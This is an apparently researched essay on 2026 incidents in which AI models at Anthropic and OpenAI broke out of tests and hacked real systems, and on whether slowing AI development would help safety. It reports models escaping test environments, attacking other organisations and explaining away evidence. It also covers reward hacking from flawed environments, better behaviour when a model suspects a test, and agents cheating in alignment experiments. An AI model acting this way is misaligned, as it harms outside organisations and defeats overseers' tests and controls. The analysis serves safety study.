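Neither company named a tight schedule as a cause of the break-ins. Anthropic came closest when it wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments "faster than our systems could vet them". These environments are simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error. If a task has a flaw, the model may earn a reward by cheating and learn to cheat elsewhere.

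In April the company stopped all changes to its environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system and its review process. Staff found problems in more than 10% of the environments and put those back into use only after fixing them. They used the break from new work to catch up on checks, as staff at the software company did during its planned buffer periods. Some flawed environments still got through, sometimes because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

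Anthropic suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to its incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other companies. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree.

The experiment shows that flawed environments can produce this kind of behaviour, but not that they caused it in the real incidents. In September Anthropic reported that it could not find a single root cause. The models' tendency to explain away evidence had not become more common during training, which suggests that the environments were not directly rewarding it. So there is good evidence that Anthropic was building environments too fast to check them, but weaker evidence that this led to the break-ins.

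Haste affected Anthropic's first investigation. The company says it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, so it used a faster search that missed the fourth one. It also relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. It later scanned 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic was probably still right to disclose quickly. It began notifying the affected organisations four days after starting its review and corrected the mistakes within six weeks.

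Outside investigators have had little chance to find schedule pressure at OpenAI. The company asked METR and Redwood to examine only events from 7 to 13 July, which excluded decisions its staff made in May and June. METR originally planned to spend two days on the premises, though OpenAI invited its researchers back twice and gave them more data (METR, 2026). The researchers lacked the Rogers Commission's legal powers and were studying why the agents misbehaved. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, so more documents may emerge.

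### Pauses and repairs

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the models it was preparing for release. It moved staff to safety and security and delayed its next major model, Astra, while it strengthened its defences (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. But product work and most research continued, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*.

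The company also now requires staff to pause the activity after a serious alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Uncertainty, which allowed the test to continue in June, should now lead staff to pause. Thiokol's engineers had no such rule to invoke the night before *Challenger*'s launch.

Anthropic had begun a large security effort in April, before anyone knew about the break-ins. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer. Because teams had to meet a standard to finish, they could not finish on time by doing the work badly. However, Anthropic overlooked tests run by outside partners, where the break-ins took place.

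After the incidents, Anthropic paused its cyber tests and some of its training. It added a monitor that blocks escape attempts and asked its partners to verify that each test is sealed off. Like the crack barriers on Liberty ships, most of these repairs used methods that engineers already understood, which helps explain how both companies could make them within weeks.

### Better scores from models that suspect a test

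Anthropic later recreated parts of the incidents as simulated tests to see whether its newer models would behave better. In one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

That is a large improvement, but Mythos 5 is a low baseline. Anthropic says it behaved unusually badly on related tests, so even an ordinary successor would probably have looked much better. The company suspects that better training environments have made its newer models less inclined to explain away evidence. It has also added pre-release tests for the behaviours seen in the incidents, so future models may improve mainly on the kinds of problem it now knows to look for.

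A more basic difficulty is that a model may notice a test and behave differently because of it. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about its break-in, the model was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers.

Suppose a model identifies 95 of 100 test scenarios as likely tests and follows the rules in all of them, but breaks the rules in two of the other five. Its measured rate of rule-breaking will be 2%, but it will break the rules 40% of the time in real work that it doesn't identify as a likely test. The measured rate would be low because the model easily recognised the test.

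A model's suspicion that its environment is simulated can also make it look worse. During its real break-in, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation and used this to justify continuing. In the recreation, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might have stopped if the systems had been real, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

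A model may behave better than usual if it thinks someone is grading its conduct, or worse if it thinks the scenario isn't real. Researchers can compare scenarios in which a model's output mentions a test with those in which it doesn't, but the output doesn't include everything that affects the model's decisions.

### No slower company for comparison

The drug studies could compare approvals just before a deadline with approvals at other times. Nobody has found a similar comparison for AI. The leading developers are all racing one another, and none has built equally capable models at an unhurried pace. Models also became much better at hacking while testing times were shrinking, so a company that spent six months on every test might have had break-ins too.

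OpenAI and Anthropic chose most of the measures described here and usually judged the results themselves. Their openness also makes them look worse than companies that disclose less. Anthropic found its incidents because it searched its records for them, and a developer that never searched would have none to report. Meta, which has published less about the problem than either company, has since said that its models also hacked real systems during tests.

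The history is also short. Anthropic's roadmap began in February 2026, and the two companies disclosed the first break-ins only in July. The FDA often needed years to discover a drug's problems.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic with access much like that of employees. Better evidence may come from them. If they and evaluators at other companies recorded how long each test took, whether a launch date cut it short, and which faults appeared later, researchers could eventually compare hurried releases with unhurried ones.

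## Whether more time would help AI safety research

Slowing AI down makes it safer only if researchers can use the extra time. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that an extra year or two would help a great deal now but would have achieved little in 2023. Others want many years, fear that a slowdown would backfire, or expect AI to do much of the safety research itself. Nobody has yet built AI as powerful as the systems they are debating, so they all base their views on ideas about how people solved hard problems in the past.

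### Something to study

When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, Amodei saw no good use for the extra time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Amodei thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal about how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He has also become more worried. AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because companies use it to help build its successors (recursive self-improvement). After the Hugging Face break-in, he fears that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them an extra year or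 two before models reach a critical level of capability.

This argument assumes that engineers learn to fix a hazard mainly from real examples of it. The case of the Liberty ships supports that assumption, since engineers who had cracked hulls to examine found a way to stop the cracks in about three months. But researchers can also do useful work before a hazard exists. The Covid-19 vaccines, for example, depended on years of earlier research. A pause in 2023 might likewise have produced better monitoring and more secure test environments in time for 2026.

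Today's models are also not the ones that worry Amodei most. The Manhattan Project's early reactors ran at too little power to reveal the xenon that later shut down the large reactor at Hanford. A fault that appears only in more capable AI could likewise escape a year of careful study of today's models.

### A wait of 60 to 90 days

In November Amodei proposed a law requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to improve future models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where he would stop the car instead.

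Forecasters have estimated how much time these waits would gain. Two of the three estimates below come from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and the third comes from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, means AI far more capable than people.

| Milestone | Delay from the proposed wait | Delay from a 14-day wait | Source |
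|---|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months (60 to 90 days' wait) | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days' wait) | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| Superintelligence | 126 days (60 days' wait) | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |

The delays are short because developers would continue their research with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Both sets of estimates use a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Lifland calls his figures highly uncertain, and they are based on assumptions that favor a longer delay: the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Still, they suggest that the proposed wait would provide a few months, well short of the year or two that Amodei wants.

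Making developers wait before relying on a new model could be useful even if it caused little overall delay, because testers would get time with the finished model first. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests a way to enforce this. A developer would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each version of a model, and could then use that version only for safety tests until a fixed number of days had passed. The wait would start at ten days and might rise to 90, since some problems, such as harmful behaviour by groups of agents, take longer to appear.

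The best precedent is the FDA's two-month follow-up rule for Covid-19 vaccines, but the FDA knew roughly how soon serious reactions appear. Nobody knows how soon serious problems appear in an AI model, so 60 to 90 days is a guess.

### Work that extra staff cannot shorten

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years. He doubts that researchers, even with AI's help, are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. The United States is not many years ahead of China, so a slowdown that long probably needs an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an agreement. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing the race.

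Nate Soares, an alignment researcher, gave a reason in 2022 why the work might take so long. In *a note about differential technological development*, he imagines that aligning AGI needs 1,000 person-years of research:

- People can do 900 of those years in parallel, in pieces that take five years each, so 180 people could finish them in five years.
- The other 100 years consist of four problems that each take 25 years, however many people work on them.

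The project therefore takes at least 25 years, although almost all of the work can be done in parallel. If AGI were 26 years away, research that brought it two years closer would be disastrous, even if it also completed all 900 years of parallel work. Soares uses this example to reject the common defence that work advancing capabilities is justified if it advances alignment more.

The numbers are invented, so the argument depends on whether alignment contains such problems. Soares expects them in theoretical work, where researchers lack the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals. He suggests that a new concept can take a generation to develop because it may need young researchers who grew up with a half-finished version of it, as he thinks happened in quantum physics. Observing how AI systems behave is much more parallel, since thousands of people can do it at once.

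Soares also suspects that alignment researchers' efforts don't combine well, because each talented newcomer tends to start a new line of work instead of speeding up an existing one. That is a problem if researchers already know which approach will work, but it could be an advantage if they don't, for the same reason that the Air Force could gain from building several prototypes.

One reader of Soares's note objected that his examples of serial work all come from mathematics and theory, whereas wartime engineering sped up because people could do so much of it in parallel. Another replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle, but that many engineers could help once somebody does. The contrast between the Manhattan Project and the war on cancer mostly supports this reply.

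Another objection is that people reason badly without experiments, so years of theory might lead nowhere. The theory may also be unnecessary, because rough methods might be good enough to align moderately capable AI, which could then help researchers develop methods for the next, more capable system. The reader who suggested this added that it works only if developers wait until the methods are ready before building the next system, so it may need a slowdown too.

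Lifland and Soares both assume that alignment lacks basic knowledge, as cancer research did in 1971. If they are right, a year or two is probably too little, and even many years might not be enough, as the long search for an HIV vaccine shows. HIV researchers had no quick way to test whether a vaccine worked, so how much Lifland's extra years would help may depend on whether someone uses the early ones to find a good test for alignment.

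### Could a slowdown backfire?

Suppose governments ban more capable AI for five years while manufacturers keep improving chips. When the ban ends, developers could train models with far more computing power, and AI might suddenly become much more capable. Safety researchers would have less time to study each level of capability than if progress had been steady. People who worry about this call the accumulated computing power an overhang.

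If such jumps were common, they should appear in the history of other technologies. But several hundred graphs of technological progress include only one reasonably clear case, the land speed record. It stalled in 1939, when the war diverted industry, and rose little until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Once drivers could get these engines, the record rose very fast for two years, but it did not quite catch up with its old trend before stalling again.

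Jumps are rare for several plausible reasons. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1975, for example, biologists replaced a temporary halt on some genetic experiments with strict guidelines. Investors and talented people also leave a field that governments have stopped. Chip makers, too, would develop chips more slowly if AI companies bought fewer.

But these reasons apply less well to a short slowdown. A company that had to delay its next model could keep selling its current one, so it would still want better chips, and its staff would have little reason to leave. Researchers could also develop better training methods during the delay and use them afterwards. Lifland estimates that delaying a training run by six weeks while research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. He therefore favours limiting the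 computing power that companies use for AI research, and annawang's proposal restricts the use of new models but allows training to continue.

Amodei opposes a complete pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to hold China back, such as controls on chip exports. The danger of falling behind depends on how close the rival is, and a country can badly misjudge that, as the missile gap and the German bomb show. A government that could monitor China's progress could better judge how much time it could safely take.

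Delay does harm even without rivals, because any cures from AI would arrive later. Amodei, who thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, lost his father to a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Critics of slow drug reviews made the same argument. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.7% of everyone alive. Suppose, very optimistically, that AI would prevent all those deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered by more than 0.7 percentage points the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone. With less optimistic assumptions about cures, a smaller reduction would be enough.

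*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, tries to weigh more of these effects. It compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045, assuming that AI does not take over. A later date gives society more time to understand the problems, but it also gives authoritarian governments more influence and prolongs a period in which war or engineered pandemics may be especially likely. Forethought estimates that the future is worth 30% to 50% more if the date is 2035 than if it is 2027, and 55% to 90% more than if it is 2045.

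Forethought describes this as a rough note, and the figures are largely judgements. They also apply less well to a deliberate slowdown. One reason Forethought expects slower, safer progress if AI arrives later is that a late arrival would probably mean AI had been hard to improve. A law that delayed AI would not make it harder to improve once the law ended.

### Restraint in other technologies

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, objects that people who fear AI could cause human extinction have treated a slowdown as too difficult to consider, even though they were willing to attempt alignment, which also looks extremely difficult. Grace thinks the idea deserves serious consideration and that the first guess about whether a slowdown would help should be "probably", but does not claim that every slowdown would.

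Her main evidence is that societies often hold back valuable technologies for safety or ethical reasons, as with nuclear power, human cloning and genetically modified food. Commercial pressure may also be weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of penicillin mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

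Grace adds that slowing AI doesn't necessarily require a treaty with every country. Funders can move money to other research, journals can withhold dangerous details, and companies can agree on when to stop. Before the Manhattan Project, the physicist Leo Szilard and others arranged for scientists to leave some nuclear research unpublished so that Germany could not use it.

These examples show that restraint is possible, but not that it is always wise. Grace's own list includes vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium. The FDA banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Restraint is also easier when few companies expect to make a fortune from a technology. AI developers have much more to gain than structural biologists, whose custom of restraint broke down.

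### AI as a safety researcher

Giving human researchers more time might matter less if AI can do the research. Automated tools made the millennium bug far cheaper to fix, but programmers understood the fault and could test each repair. Where researchers can check safety work in a similar way, AI is already speeding it up greatly.

Mathematical proofs are the clearest case, because a computer can check every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude took 11 days to write a computer-checked proof of the theorem, which Andrew Wiles first proved in 1995. Mathematicians had been working together on a computer-checked version since 2024. Claude wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems, working largely on its own.

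The same method can make software safer. Anthropic and a company called Theorem used Claude to prove security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Such proofs used to take experts years. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years.

That comparison slightly overstates Claude's achievement, because the seL4 proof showed that the program does what its specification requires, while Claude's proofs show only that programs will not crash in certain ways. They cover 239 test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes and a simplified model of the computer (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). The proofs are still a large gain for security, but they would not have prevented Anthropic's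 break-ins, which began with a misunderstanding about an internet connection.

AI has also made progress on alignment. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment on how a weak model can train a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A method scored 0 if the stronger model ended up no better than its teacher, and 1 if it reached its full potential. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Claude reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method scored 0.94 on new mathematics tasks and 0.47 on coding, but produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a full-sized model, Claude Sonnet 4.

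A later experiment had broader success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave each team of five Claude agents up to 48 hours to reduce one of ten known faults in small models, such as deception or flattering users. The teams reduced all ten faults, and the improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

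Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while each person had up to eight hours to design a method and could not improve it after seeing a result. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person, so a laboratory could afford to let agents try many more ideas.

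### Problems without an automatic check

Both alignment experiments gave the agents a score to improve. Anthropic chose the first problem because it had a single, objective measure of success, and says that most alignment problems are not so neat. Some agents still cheated. One was supposed to train a model to judge whether code was correct, but ran the code and read off the answers instead. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those results. They could recognise it because they had written down what the agents were not allowed to do.

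Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute doubt that this success will extend to the most important questions. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody can safely put a dangerous AI in charge of something vital to see whether it misbehaves. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge what the results mean for real use. Experts often get such judgements wrong, and computers cannot check them.

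Combining the evidence is also hard, because tests with the same blind spot can all miss the same fault, just as rival approaches that rest on one premise can all fail together. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to make shared errors more common, because copies of a model have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. Training also rewards a model for work that looks right to human reviewers, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones reviewers don't notice.

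Human researchers also make shared mistakes, and in most sciences later experiments correct them. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment lacks this protection, since a company might release a dangerous system before anyone found the error. That seems too pessimistic about the present, because the break-ins of 2026 exposed errors in both companies' safety work without causing a catastrophe. But it may prove right later, when a similar error could do far more damage, and this is a strong reason to slow down while mistakes are still survivable.

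*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates experiments from conceptual work, which includes deciding what alignment means and how to measure it. AI is well suited to experiments, but conceptual work is harder to automate because nobody has a reliable way to tell whether it is making progress. Cotton-Barratt also notes that AI needs largely the same abilities for alignment experiments as for capabilities research, so when it gets better at one, it will usually get better at the other. Faster experiments alone may therefore not help safety catch up.

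Cotton-Barratt therefore wants researchers to work on better measures, which automated agents could then try to improve. Anthropic similarly expects the main obstacle to shift from coming up with ideas to evaluating them. If human judgement now takes a fifth of the time in alignment research, AI that did everything else instantly would make the work only five times as fast. Capabilities research could speed up more, because developers can score much more of it automatically.
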